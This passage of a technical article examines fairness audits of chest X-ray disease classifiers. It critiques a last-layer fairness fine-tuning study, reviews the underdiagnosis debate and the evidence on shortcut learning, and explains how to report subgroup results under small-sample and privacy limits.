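Moukheiber and colleagues first trained a network on about 190,000 MIMIC-CXR images to predict all 14 labels, giving extra weight to positive examples of rare findings. They then froze everything but the last layer and retrained it on 2,500 randomly chosen studies from each of the eight groups, 20,000 in total. This makes the groups equal in size, but disease rates can still differ between them. If a finding is present in 6 percent of one group's X-rays and 2 percent of another's, the retraining data contain 150 positives from the first and 50 from the second. In the bird example,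 balancing this way would give equal numbers of photos with land and water backgrounds, but most of the water birds would still be on water.

The team also added a fairness penalty, which raises the training loss when error rates differ between groups. They adapted it from *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* by Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023), whose experiments show why it makes sense to change only the last layer. Mao and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in photos of celebrities and used the equalized odds difference to compare errors for men and women. When they applied the penalty to the whole network, the difference was 0.000 on the training photos but 0.499 on new ones, because a large network can equalise its errors on the training photos by memorising them. When they retrained only the last layer on balanced photos with the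 penalty, the difference on new photos was 0.107.

### Why the penalty depends on prevalence

The penalty for missed disease compares each group with everyone else. For one finding and one group, it is:

|sum of (1 − score) over the group's positives / all images in the group − the same ratio for everyone else|

A positive that scores 0.9 adds 0.1 to the sum, and one that scores 0.2 adds 0.8, so the average of (1 − score) among positives works as a smooth miss rate. But the formula divides the sum by all the images in the group instead of by its positives, so each ratio is the smooth miss rate multiplied by the finding's prevalence in that group.

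Suppose the smooth miss rate is 0.20 for everyone, and the finding is present in 10 percent of one group and 2 percent of other patients. The ratios are 0.020 and 0.004, so training penalises the classifier even though its miss rates are equal. If the miss rate is instead 0.10 in that group and 0.50 in other patients, both ratios are 0.010 and the penalty is zero, although the miss rate is five times as high in other patients.

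The division also makes the penalty nearly insensitive to missed cases of rare findings. At 3 percent prevalence in every group, a gap of 30 percentage points in the miss rate adds 0.009 to the penalty. The same gap in the false positive rate adds 0.291, because that term is multiplied by the share of images without the finding, which is 97 percent. The team gives rarer labels only slightly more weight. A label with 3 percent prevalence gets 0.97, and one with 33 percent gets 0.67. Training with this penalty therefore acts mostly on false positives, even though misses are the main concern in a triage audit.

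Mao and colleagues use the same division, but it causes no problem there because their retraining photos contain equal numbers of blond men, blond women, other men and other women. Prevalence is therefore one half among both men and women, and the formula only halves every gap. The X-ray team applied the formula to data without this balance. Dividing misses by the number of positives, and false alarms by the number of negatives, would fix the problem.

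A smaller difference is batch size. Mao and colleagues computed the penalty on all their retraining photos at once, while the X-ray team trained on 32 images at a time. If the team also computed the penalty on 32 images, a finding with 3 percent prevalence would have about one positive per batch, and at least six of the eight groups would usually have none.

### The published results

The team tested four versions of the classifier on 2,500 images, flagging every score above 0.5. It calculated the equalized odds difference across the eight groups for each label and averaged the 14 results. It also calculated a combined score, which Mao and colleagues introduced:

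combined score = weighted accuracy − equalized odds difference

| Version | AUC | Equalized odds difference | Weighted accuracy | Combined score, printed | Combined score, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.7861 | 0.4243 | 0.6438 | 0.2195 | 0.2195 |
| Last layer retrained, unbalanced sample | 0.7800 | 0.3811 | 0.6292 | 0.2481 | 0.2481 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 0.7806 | 0.3677 | 0.6526 | 0.2579 | 0.2849 |
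| Balanced groups plus penalty | 0.7763 | 0.3224 | 0.6045 | 0.2820 | 0.2821 |

Moukheiber and colleagues conclude that their own method, in the last row, offers the best trade-off because it has the highest combined score. But the printed score for Deep Feature Reweighting doesn't match the other numbers in its row. Subtracting 0.3677 from 0.6526 gives 0.2849, which would put Deep Feature Reweighting first.

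The misprint could instead be in the row's weighted accuracy. If 0.6526 should read 0.6256, the combined score would be exactly the printed 0.2579. But the team writes that standard training had the second-highest weighted accuracy, which is true only if Deep Feature Reweighting scored 0.6526. The ranking is still uncertain, though a difference of 0.003 between the top two would mean little.

The combined score is a poor way to choose between classifiers. A classifier that never flags anyone has a sensitivity and a false positive rate of zero in every group, so its equalized odds difference is zero. If weighted accuracy is the average of the accuracy on images with the finding and the accuracy on images without it, as the name suggests, this classifier has a weighted accuracy of 0.5. Its combined score is then 0.50, far above the scores of all four versions in the table.

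On the same definition, guessing scores 0.5. Standard training scored 0.1438 above that, and the team's method scored 0.1045 above it, so the method lost 27 percent of the lead over guessing while cutting the disparity by 24 percent. Replacing 27 percent of the original classifier's answers with coin flips would lower accuracy by the same amount and shrink every real gap between groups by 27 percent.

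The new classifier is only slightly worse at telling ill patients from healthy ones, since its AUC fell by 0.01. Retraining probably moved many scores across the fixed threshold of 0.5, which lowered accuracy and changed the gaps between groups without changing the order of patients much. Choosing new thresholds might recover most of the lost accuracy, but it might also bring back some of the disparity.

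The table also suggests that balancing the groups may have achieved little. The equalized odds difference fell by 0.102 in total. Retraining on an unbalanced sample accounts for 0.043 of that, balancing the eight groups for 0.013, and the penalty with its label weights for 0.045. This is the reverse of what Hill and colleagues found, although they measured accuracy in the worst group instead of a gap. If retraining works because the sample is balanced, an unbalanced sample shouldn't have reduced the difference by three times as much as balancing did. The result could be due to chance or to a shift in scores relative to the threshold.

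The team published no sensitivity or false positive rate for any of the eight groups, and no gaps for race, insurance or income alone. Readers therefore can't tell which patients the classifier serves badly, such as whether non-White patients from poor areas do worse than others. They also can't tell whether combining the attributes revealed anything that separate comparisons would have missed.

### What 2,500 test images can support

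If the test set has the same mix as the full dataset, the largest group has about 650 of the 2,500 images and the smallest has about 68, or 84 if the eight rows make up the whole dataset. For a finding with 3 percent prevalence, 68 images would contain about two positives. With two, the measured sensitivity can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent.

The team didn't publish the number of positives in each group or estimate how large a gap chance would produce, so the table below comes from a calculation that was not part of the study. It assumes that the classifier has a true sensitivity of 0.70 in all eight groups, that each finding is equally common in all of them, and that every image comes from a different patient.

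| Prevalence of the finding | Positives in the largest group | Positives in the smallest group | Average gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20 | 2 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 65 | 7 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 130 | 14 | 0.23 |
| 30% | 196 | 20 | 0.19 |

About half of the 14 labels in MIMIC-CXR have a prevalence below 8 percent, and the rest range from about 12 to 33 percent. Averaged over labels with these prevalences, a perfectly fair classifier would show a sensitivity gap of roughly 0.40, or 0.36 with the larger group sizes. The study reports a gap of 0.4243 for standard training, nearly all of which could be due to chance.

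This is a rough estimate because it depends on a sensitivity the team didn't report. At a true sensitivity of 0.90, the gap expected by chance for a 3 percent finding falls from 0.57 to 0.33, since a rate near 0 or 1 varies less by chance. Repeat X-rays of the same patient raise the estimate. The equalized odds difference is also never smaller than the sensitivity gap.

The same effect complicates the comparison between methods. All four versions were presumably tested on the same images, so some of the chance variation cancels out, and the fall from 0.42 to 0.32 is better evidence than either number alone. But if retraining pushed sensitivity for many findings towards 0 or 1, the measured gap would shrink even if the classifier had been fair all along.

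Moukheiber and colleagues report averages over "100 random trials" without explaining what varied. Mao and colleagues, whose evaluation they follow, repeated their training with 20 random seeds. If Moukheiber's team did the same and kept the same 2,500 test images, the sampling error in that test set affects all 100 trials, and averaging can't remove it. If the team drew new test images each time, the comparison between methods is much more reliable, but the reported gaps are still too large, because chance widens the gap in every trial. The team also gives no standard deviation, which would have shown how much the trials differed.

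### Auditing the same data again

The easiest improvements to the audit need no new training or images. The team could run a permutation test to see how often chance alone produces an average equalized odds difference of 0.4243 or more. To compare methods, it could choose thresholds that give every version the same overall false positive rate for each finding, then compare sensitivities. This would show whether a classifier is fairer or just flags more or fewer people.

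A larger test set would help most. Pham and colleagues used one from MIMIC-CXR that was about 32 times as large. At that size, the smallest of the eight groups would have about 2,100 images, with about 64 positives for a finding present in 3 percent of images.

Cross-fitting would let the auditor test on every image. The auditor divides the patients into five parts, trains a network on four, scores the images in the fifth, and repeats this for each part, so every image is scored by a network that never saw that patient. The smallest group would have all 5,261 of its images for testing, including about 158 positives for a finding present in 3 percent of images. The average gap due to chance would fall from 57 percentage points to about 7, or to between 9 and 10 if repeat X-rays double the variance. But the auditor has to train five networks, and the result describes the training method rather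 than any one network a hospital might use.

To test the fairness penalty again, the team would need to separate positives from negatives. Balancing the diseases within groups as well, as Mao and colleagues did with hair colour, would greatly shrink the retraining set. For a single finding with 3 percent prevalence, the smallest group's 158 positives would limit every group to 158 images with the finding and 158 without it, or about 2,500 retraining images in total instead of 20,000. Al Noman and colleagues faced this problem when they retrained their intensive care model on equal numbers from 30 groups. They left deaths out of the balancing partly because including them would have created up to 60 groups, and the rarest would have limited the sample size of all the others.

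An X-ray audit should also use each patient's own insurance, as that study did, and include only patients under 65. An outside auditor would have to leave out income, but a team with access to patients' addresses could include it.

By the earlier estimate, MIMIC-CXR has about 6,200 images from Black patients on Medicaid, so cross-fitting would yield about 190 positives for a finding present in 3 percent of images. That is just enough to detect a 10-point gap in sensitivity, with 0.70 in this group and 0.80 for everyone else, if each positive comes from a different patient. Dividing the group by area income leaves about 95 positives in each half and raises the smallest detectable gap to about 13 points, and repeat X-rays of the same patients would raise it further.

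An auditor can make better use of the same images by measuring the underdiagnosis rate. The 6,200 images come from roughly 1,100 patients, or 550 in each income half. If two thirds of them are ill and the auditor keeps one X-ray per patient, each half has about 370 ill patients, enough to detect an underdiagnosis rate about 7 points above a general rate of 20 percent. The auditor could compare all eight groups mainly on this rate and report sensitivities for individual findings alongside it, each with its number of positives.

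## Finding out why a group's error rate differs

Suppose an audit finds that a classifier wrongly classifies 27 percent of ill Black patients on Medicaid as healthy, compared with 20 percent of ill patients overall, and the gap is too large to be explained by chance. The auditor still doesn't know what to fix. These patients may be younger than the rest, or have diseases that are harder to see. Their labels may be wrong more often. The classifier may distinguish ill patients from healthy ones less well on their X-rays, or the shared threshold may not suit their scores.

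*Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, tallied the causes of bias that researchers name. Unrepresentative data made up 38 percent of the mentions, algorithm design 21 percent and faulty labels 19 percent. These percentages show how often researchers blame each cause, not how much of a gap it produces.

### The 2021 underdiagnosis study

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published the best-known audit of this kind, a study of underdiagnosis, in 2021. They used MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH collection and a pool of all three, which held 707,626 images. For each of these four datasets, they trained the same type of network five times from different random starting points, averaged the results and applied one threshold to all patients.

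In MIMIC-CXR, underdiagnosis rates were higher for patients who were female, Black, Hispanic, under 20 or on Medicaid. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert and in the pooled data. In the NIH collection, the highest rates were among men and patients over 80. The NIH hospital admits only people whose illness its researchers are studying, so its patients may not resemble those of an ordinary hospital. The results for race and insurance come from MIMIC-CXR alone, and about 100,000 of its X-rays had neither attribute recorded.

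The team combined attributes only two at a time, so the study has no underdiagnosis rate for Black women on Medicaid. Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women. The highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid, but these groups are small. Patients under 20 account for 2.2 percent of the images. If age and race were unrelated, the test set would contain about 150 images from Black patients under 20, and only those from ill patients count towards the rate.

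After the team excluded Medicare patients and groups of 15 or fewer, the smallest remaining groups did not consistently have the highest underdiagnosis rates. They probably would have if a shortage of training examples were the only cause of underdiagnosis.

The study's confidence intervals measure only how much the results varied across five training runs. All five networks used the same training images and the same 36,421 test images, so the intervals don't include the uncertainty from which patients happened to be in the test set. By the earlier estimate, a test set of this size has about 110 Black patients on Medicaid, of whom perhaps 73 are ill. With 73 patients and an underdiagnosis rate of 25 percent, the margin of error is about plus or minus 10 percentage points. If these patients' diseases happened to be unusually faint on the images, all five networks would miss many of them, and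 the interval would be narrow around a rate that is too high.

Groups with high underdiagnosis rates tended to have low overdiagnosis rates. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that random errors would have raised both rates, so the networks must be biased towards classifying patients in these groups as healthy. The pattern rules out random error as the whole explanation. But it would also appear if the networks distinguished ill from healthy patients equally well in every group and merely gave some groups higher "no finding" scores.

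A third measure showed the opposite pattern for age and sex. When the networks labeled a patient healthy, they were correct more often for women than for men, and for younger patients than for older ones. Fewer young patients are ill, so a "healthy" label is more likely to be correct for them even if the network misses a larger share of the young patients who are ill.

### The dispute over the cause

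Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, argued that the study couldn't separate a biased classifier from biased data. They note that groups can differ in their make-up (such as age), in how common each disease is, and in how accurate the labels are. With the first two differences, the same shadow on the lung still means the same thing in every group, but label bias breaks this link between image and disease because doctors may record the shadow as disease in one group and overlook it in another.

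Differences in disease prevalence can produce the reported pattern. In CheXpert, the label "no finding" applies to 7 to 9 percent of women over 40, depending on their race. Among women under 40, it applies to 14 percent of Asian, 15 percent of White and 21 percent of Black patients. A network that learns these differences will give younger women higher "no finding" scores whether or not they are ill, so more of those who are ill will score above the threshold used for all patients.

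Faulty labels can distort the audit as well as the classifier. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues divided their data at random, so the test labels have the same faults as the training labels. Suppose doctors overlook disease in 20 of 100 ill patients in one group, and the reports describe those 20 as healthy. If a classifier has learned to repeat the doctors' mistakes, its output matches all 20 labels and the audit records no errors. A better classifier that recognises all 100 patients as ill is counted as making 20 errors.

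However, those 20 errors would count as overdiagnosis, because the label is "healthy" and the classifier's output is "ill". In the 2021 study, the groups with high underdiagnosis had low overdiagnosis. Disease that doctors overlooked therefore can't have made a fair classifier look unfair in that study. It more likely hid part of the true gap.

The opposite label error could explain some of it. Suppose the labelling software marks 5 percent of healthy patients as ill. In a group of 1,000 with 700 ill patients, 15 healthy people end up among the "ill". In a younger group of 1,000 with 400 ill patients, 30 do. If the classifier truly misses 20 percent of ill patients in both groups and correctly calls 70 percent of healthy patients healthy, the measured underdiagnosis rates are:

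older group: (0.2 × 700 + 0.7 × 15) / 715 = 0.210

younger group: (0.2 × 400 + 0.7 × 30) / 430 = 0.235

The 2.5-percentage-point gap comes entirely from labels that are equally unreliable in both groups. Bernhardt and colleagues note that the CheXpert software's F1 score for "no finding" was only 0.76 against radiologists' labels. The F1 score combines the share of cases the software finds with the share of its positive results that are correct.

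Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) raised confounding as an objection in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*. A confounder is a third factor that differs between the groups and also affects the error rate. If Medicaid patients are younger and the classifier misses more disease in young people, an audit will show a gap between insurance groups even if insurance itself has no effect on the error rate.

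Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied to both letters. Lee (2022) reports in *Diagnosis*, a news item in The Pathologist, that they accepted the points about prevalence, training on biased data and the text-mined "no finding" label, but maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers have to address before hospitals use the classifiers. They had already argued in their original paper that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even where prevalence differs, because patients whom the classifier misses are worse off whatever the reason.

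Neither position refutes the other. As far as the labels can be trusted, the 2021 results are evidence that classifiers trained in the usual way mislabel ill patients as healthy more often in some groups than in others. The results don't show why, which a hospital needs to know to fix the problem.

### Comparing similar patients

The simplest check for confounding is to compare patients of similar age. Suppose a classifier misses 30 percent of ill patients under 40 and 15 percent of older ones, regardless of race. If 40 percent of ill Black patients and 20 percent of ill White patients are under 40, the overall rates are:

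Black patients: 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.21

White patients: 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.18

Within each age band there is no gap. To get one adjusted figure per group, the auditor applies the same age mix to both:

age-adjusted rate = sum over age bands of (band's share of all ill patients × group's rate in that band)

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, made a broader version of this comparison. They trained networks on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and measured error rates by race on the ordinary test sets. They then resampled each test set with replacement, so that the racial groups were the same size and had similar ages and disease rates, and measured the error rates again. The table gives their MIMIC-CXR results for Black and White patients, at a threshold that gave an overall false positive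 rate of 0.20.

| Label and group | AUC | Sensitivity | False positive rate | AUC, matched | Sensitivity, matched | False positive rate, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, White | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| No finding, Black | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Effusion, White | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Effusion, Black | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

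For "no finding", the false positive rate is the underdiagnosis rate. Matching reduced the gap in this rate between Black and White patients from 6 percentage points to 1, so differences in the matched characteristics account for most of the gap. The sensitivity gap for pleural effusion remained at 5 points after matching.

Matching disease rates changes the underdiagnosis rate, even though that rate counts only ill patients and adding or removing healthy ones can't affect it. The mix of diseases is a likely explanation. Among X-rays with some abnormality, pleural effusion appears in 38 percent of White patients' and 27 percent of Black patients'. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that effusions were less common among the patients their networks missed than among ill patients in general, while lung lesions were more common. A group with fewer effusions therefore has more of the diseases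 that networks miss.

The matched results are less precise than they look. After matching, the 95 percent interval for Asian patients' underdiagnosis rate narrowed from 0.15–0.19 to 0.18–0.19, but the test set still had only 562 Asian patients, and drawing the same images repeatedly can't add information.

The auditor should also separate portable X-rays, which staff take at the bedside, from those of patients who can stand. Rafferty and Rajan kept only X-rays in which the beam passes from back to front, because the view affects how well a network trained on one dataset works on another. They also warn that intensive care images often show breathing tubes and chest drains, which a network can learn to associate with a diagnosis. Drains are used to treat a collapsed lung, so a network that relies on them will detect patients who have already been treated and miss those who still need treatment.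 If a larger share of one group's cases in the test data are untreated, the network's sensitivity for that group will be lower. Comparing groups only on X-rays without drains would show whether the network can detect the collapsed lung itself.

Each of these splits leaves fewer patients to compare. Dividing 73 ill patients into three age bands and two views leaves about 12 in each combination. When a group is small, the auditor can fit one regression to the ill patients from all groups, with whether the classifier missed the disease as the outcome and age, view, disease and group as predictors. The larger groups then supply most of the information about the effects of age and view, but the auditor must assume that these effects are the same in every group.

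Adjustment can also remove too much. Suppose Medicaid patients more often need a bedside X-ray because they waited longer for care and arrived sicker. Comparing only bedside X-rays might make the gap disappear, yet the classifier would still miss more Medicaid patients. An audit therefore needs the raw gap to show who gets missed and the adjusted gap to help explain why.

### A shifted threshold or poorer discrimination

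If a gap remains after matching, the next step is to compare the groups' ROC curves. A ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. If two groups have the same curve but the shared threshold puts them at different points on it, the gap comes from the threshold alone. If one group's curve lies below the other's, the classifier is worse at distinguishing that group's X-rays with the disease from those without it.

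The effusion results in MIMIC-CXR look like the effect of a shifted threshold. The network gave Black patients lower scores, so it missed more of their effusions but also gave them fewer false alarms, and their AUC was slightly higher than that of White patients. In CheXpert, the matched AUC for effusion was 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for White patients, and sensitivity was 0.72 and 0.78. Poorer discrimination seems to explain part of the sensitivity gap there.

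Two groups' ROC curves can have the same AUC but differ near the false positive rate that the hospital would accept, so the auditor should compare them there. One way is to find the threshold that gives each group a false positive rate of 10 percent, then compare sensitivities at those thresholds. But if a cell has only five positives, its ROC curve rises in at most five steps, and no method can distinguish a shifted threshold from poor discrimination.

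Glocker and colleagues also tested each network on the other hospital's patients. On MIMIC-CXR, the network trained on Stanford patients had the same underdiagnosis rates as the one trained on Boston patients, 0.25 for Black patients and 0.19 for White patients. The team took this as evidence that the gap comes from the make-up of the test set rather than from something the network learned. But "no finding" is more common among Black patients than White patients in both collections, so both networks could have learned the same association between race and "no finding".

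### Relabelling a sample

None of these comparisons can correct a wrong label. Bernhardt and colleagues consider new labels the most effective remedy for label bias, and possibly the only one. An audit needs new labels only for a random sample from each group. Radiologists can read the sample without knowing the patient's group, the old label or the classifier's output, and the auditor can then recalculate the error rates on it.

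The sample that radiologists review has to include images on which the classifier and the label agree. If they review only the disagreements, measured performance can only improve, because every label they change turns a classifier error into a correct answer, and images where both the classifier and the label are wrong never get reviewed.

Finding out whether labels are worse for one group takes more images than most teams relabel. Distinguishing a 10 percent label error rate from a 5 percent one with the usual 80 percent power requires about 430 images from each group. A smaller sample can still expose a serious problem, such as a subgroup in which half the patients the classifier supposedly missed turn out to be healthy. Radiologists can't see disease that leaves no trace on the X-ray, so if a patient had a CT scan soon afterwards, its result makes a better label.

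### Predicting insurance from an X-ray

A classifier can also make errors by relying on a shortcut, a feature that often appears with the disease in the training data but isn't a sign of it. If most training patients with pneumonia are old, a classifier may learn to look for signs of age in the bones. It will then often miss pneumonia in young patients. A classifier can use insurance as a shortcut only if X-rays contain some trace of the patient's insurance, and several teams have looked for one.

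Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, trained networks to predict patient attributes from MIMIC-CXR images. The AUC was 1.00 for sex, 0.90 for being 60 or older and 0.70 for having Medicaid. Age can explain the Medicaid result, because a patient's age alone also predicted Medicaid with an AUC of 0.70. Maps of the image regions that influenced the network highlighted joints and the edges of bones, which change with age.

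Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, tried to rule out that explanation. They used only frontal images labeled "no finding", with no medical devices, from patients under 65. This left 41,571 images from MIMIC-CXR and 10,220 from CheXpert. They trained networks to distinguish patients with public insurance (Medicaid or Medicare) from those with private insurance. The best AUC was 0.67 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.68 in CheXpert. Models that used age, race and sex without an image reached at most 0.59. A network trained and tested only on White patients still reached 0.67.

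The signal was spread across the image. The AUC stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 when the team blanked out one ninth of the image at a time, and between 0.61 and 0.65 when they kept only one ninth. A printed mark in one corner would have given a different pattern. Chen and colleagues suggest that the networks pick up traces of equipment, clinical settings or the route by which patients reach care. A network trained by Rafferty and Rajan supports this indirectly, since it could tell almost perfectly which of several public datasets an X-ray came from.

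Ordinary medical differences could also explain the result. People under 65 qualify for Medicare mainly through disability, so the publicly insured group probably includes more people with long-term illness. Some of the "normal" X-rays will also show disease that the labelling software missed. The team sorted ages into three broad bands, 1 to 39, 40 to 49 and 50 to 64. If the comparison models used those bands, a network that can estimate age more precisely from bones had an advantage over them. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the insurance signal affects diagnosis.

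### Encoding an attribute and using it

A network can contain information about a patient's race without using it to detect disease. For example, its last layer might give no weight to the features that reflect race. Researchers often test for such information by freezing a disease network, replacing its last layer and training the new layer to predict race. Glocker and colleagues showed that a positive result proves little. The new layer identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78 when the network had been trained to detect disease in CheXpert, 0.78 when it had been trained only on ordinary photographs, and 0.67 when its weights were random.

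The photograph network can't have learned to use race in diagnosing chest disease, yet it passed the test just as well. An auditor can conclude from a failed test that a network doesn't use the attribute, but a pass leaves the question open. Glocker and colleagues then examined the distributions of the disease network's features and outputs and found no strong evidence that it used race, though they could not exclude a weak effect.

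Jabbour and colleagues tested directly whether networks use attributes such as sex or insurance to diagnose pneumonia. They trained one network on data in which the attribute and pneumonia coincided perfectly and another on data in which the two were unrelated, then tested both networks on patients among whom the two were unrelated. In MIMIC-CXR, linking pneumonia to sex cut the AUC from 0.78 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Linking it to insurance also lowered the AUC, but the network still learned something about pneumonia itself. Networks will therefore use an attribute as a shortcut if it predicts disease in the training data. In real data, the link between insurance and disease is much weaker than in this experiment, and its effect on a classifier could be small.

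In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for shortcuts in 3,456 networks trained on MIMIC-CXR with different methods and settings. Networks whose features contained more information about an attribute tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease. For "no finding", the correlation was 0.82 for age and 0.81 for sex and race combined (White men compared with Black women). For effusion and race, it was 0.71.

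This is better evidence than a single network's ability to predict race, because the gap changes along with the encoding. It still doesn't prove a shortcut, since a training method that removes racial information may also shift the scores relative to the threshold, and that alone could shrink a gap. An auditor who can retrain the classifier can test for a shortcut more directly by balancing the training data so that the attribute and the disease are unrelated, as Jabbour and colleagues did, and seeing whether the gap shrinks on the same test patients.

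### When the classifier moves to another hospital

A shortcut that works in one hospital may fail in another, so gaps can change when a classifier is used somewhere new. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested networks trained on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from Boston, on images from five other collections. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere too, but fairness carried over much less reliably. In detecting effusion, the networks with the smallest gaps between age groups in Boston also had the smallest gaps elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.98. In detecting collapsed lung, the correlation for gaps between groups defined by both sex and race was −0.50, so the fairer networks in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of finding and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had only a weak positive one.

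The team also worked out where a new gap comes from. For two groups:

gap at the new hospital = gap at the old hospital + change in the first group's error rate − change in the second group's error rate

A "no finding" classifier trained at Stanford had almost the same underdiagnosis rate for women and men there. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of about 3 points. An auditor in Boston would look for something that differs between the two sites more for women than for men, such as age or the mix of diseases.

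Choosing the network with the smallest gap at the first hospital was a poor way to get a small gap at the next. On average, over 42 combinations of dataset, finding and attribute, it worked better to choose the network whose features revealed least about the attribute. This fits the idea that shortcuts cause some of the gaps. But a hospital can't replace an audit on its own patients with one from another hospital, however careful.

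### Vision-language models and radiologists

Newer classifiers often learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports instead of from labels. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) audited one of them, CheXzero, in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. CheXzero compares an X-ray with two sentences, such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia", and picks the closer match. Such a network can't have learned labelling software's errors, because it wasn't trained on the labels, but it could still have learned from the reports to miss diseases that radiologists overlooked.

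On MIMIC-CXR, CheXzero's underdiagnosis rates were higher for women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40, much as in 2021. The rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points. CheXzero was trained on MIMIC-CXR, and the group sizes match those of the full dataset, so the results seem to include training images. In a separate comparison on MIMIC-CXR images not used in training, CheXzero had smaller gaps than a conventional classifier, but the conventional classifier usually had smaller gaps on the other collections.

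The study's main advance is that it compares CheXzero with radiologists. For 666 CheXpert images, the team had reference labels from radiologists, which avoid the errors of text-mining software, and separate readings by three other radiologists. On the findings the team highlights, CheXzero was about as accurate as those three or better, but its rate of missed disease differed more between groups than theirs did, especially between White men and Black women.

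The subgroups behind that result are tiny. About 5 percent of CheXpert images come from Black patients, so 666 images with the same mix would include about 36 from Black patients, about 18 of them from Black women, and only some of those would show a given finding. Yet the team reports a p-value of about 10^−206 when comparing White men with Black women on enlargement of the mediastinum, the region between the lungs. No test on so few patients can justify that figure. The p-value probably comes from treating 1,000 bootstrap resamples as if they were 1,000 independent observations, in which case drawing more resamples would make it even smaller.

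The study's intervals have a similar problem. On the Spanish PadChest images, the largest gap between women and men was 24.1 percentage points, for multiple nodules, with an interval of 22.5 to 26.0. Only 102 images showed that finding, and if half came from women, the margin of error should be around 15 points either way instead of 2. The largest of 48 gaps is also likely to be an overestimate. The evidence is much firmer for age, where the gap exceeded 20 points for 45 of the 48 findings, although age also changes which diseases people have and how those diseases look on an X-ray.

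Yang, Liu and colleagues suggest that CheXzero's gaps come from the demographic information it encodes. A new last layer trained on its features recognised Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while three radiologists did little better than guessing on the same 480 X-rays. This doesn't show that CheXzero uses race, according to the argument of Glocker and colleagues. Yang, Liu and colleagues also added the patient's attribute to the sentences, as in "The female patient has pneumonia". This reduced the gaps for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia, so it didn't establish the cause either.

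## Reporting the audit and acting on it

An audit of eight cells and 14 findings produces 112 results, most of which rest on too few patients to act on. A useful report shows which ones. The simplest format is one table per finding, with one row per cell. The example below is a row from the pleural effusion table, printed vertically and with invented numbers. It compares the cell with all other patients, for whom the classifier flags 960 of 1,200 positives, a sensitivity of 0.80.

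| Column | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Cell | Black, Medicaid, low-income area |
| Patients | 240 |
| Positives | 60, of whom the classifier flagged 36 |
| Raw sensitivity | 0.60 |
| 95% Wilson interval | 0.47 to 0.71 |
| Shrunken estimate | 0.68 |
| Test against all other patients | p = 0.0002 (threshold 0.006) |
| Verdict | Gap shown |

The threshold is Bonferroni-corrected for eight planned comparisons. The shrunken estimate moves 0.60 towards 0.74, the value predicted from the cell's race, insurance and income, based on the assumption that cells typically differ from such predictions by 5 percentage points. It suggests that the gap is real but probably closer to 12 points than to 20.

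Each row gets at least one of three verdicts. "Gap shown" means that the difference passed the corrected test. "Gap ruled out beyond 10 points" means that the cell passed an equivalence test with that margin, which the auditor set in advance. Rows that pass neither test get "too few data". A row can get both of the first two verdicts, since with thousands of positives a 3-point gap can pass both tests. "No significant difference" shouldn't be used as a verdict, because readers take it to mean that the groups are equal.

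A row marked "too few data" is more useful if it also gives the number of positives the comparison needs. Detecting a sensitivity of 0.70 in one group, against 0.80 for everyone else, takes about 165 positives from that group. A group with 19 is 146 short, and at 3 percent prevalence, finding them would require labelling about 4,900 more of its images.

### Why small cells belong in the table

In most X-ray audits, the majority of rows would be marked "too few data". Leaving them out could lead readers to mistake an untested subgroup for one that passed.

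Readers can also pool small rows from several hospitals, provided each hospital publishes them. Suppose a hospital's classifier flags 7 of 12 positives in a cell. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is 0.32 to 0.81, which includes the 0.80 sensitivity for other patients. If five hospitals each report 7 of 12, the pooled result is 35 of 60 and the interval narrows to 0.46 to 0.70, which excludes 0.80. Pooling works only if the hospitals use the same classifier, threshold and definition of the finding.

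### What privacy rules hide

Small counts can identify people. If a table shows one Black patient on Medicaid with a rare disease, a neighbour or employer may know who that is. All of Us, the US research programme whose records Souligne and Subbian used, therefore bars researchers from publishing any count of 1 to 20 participants, or any figures that would let a reader work out such a count.

Hiding a small count is difficult mostly because other figures in the report can reveal it. Replacing "5 positives" with "20 or fewer" doesn't help if the table still gives a sensitivity of 0.40 and a Wilson interval of 0.12 to 0.77, because only 2 out of 5 produces those numbers. Totals can also reveal the count. If the report gives 480 positives for all Black patients and the other cells for Black patients add up to 475, a reader can subtract to get the hidden 5. The auditor then has to hide a second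 cell to protect the first.

Missed patients are participants too, so the rule, read strictly, also applies to counts of them. At a sensitivity of 0.80, a cell needs 105 positives to have more than 20 misses. Nearly every intersectional cell in an X-ray audit is likely to have fewer, so the audit could not report its exact miss rate.

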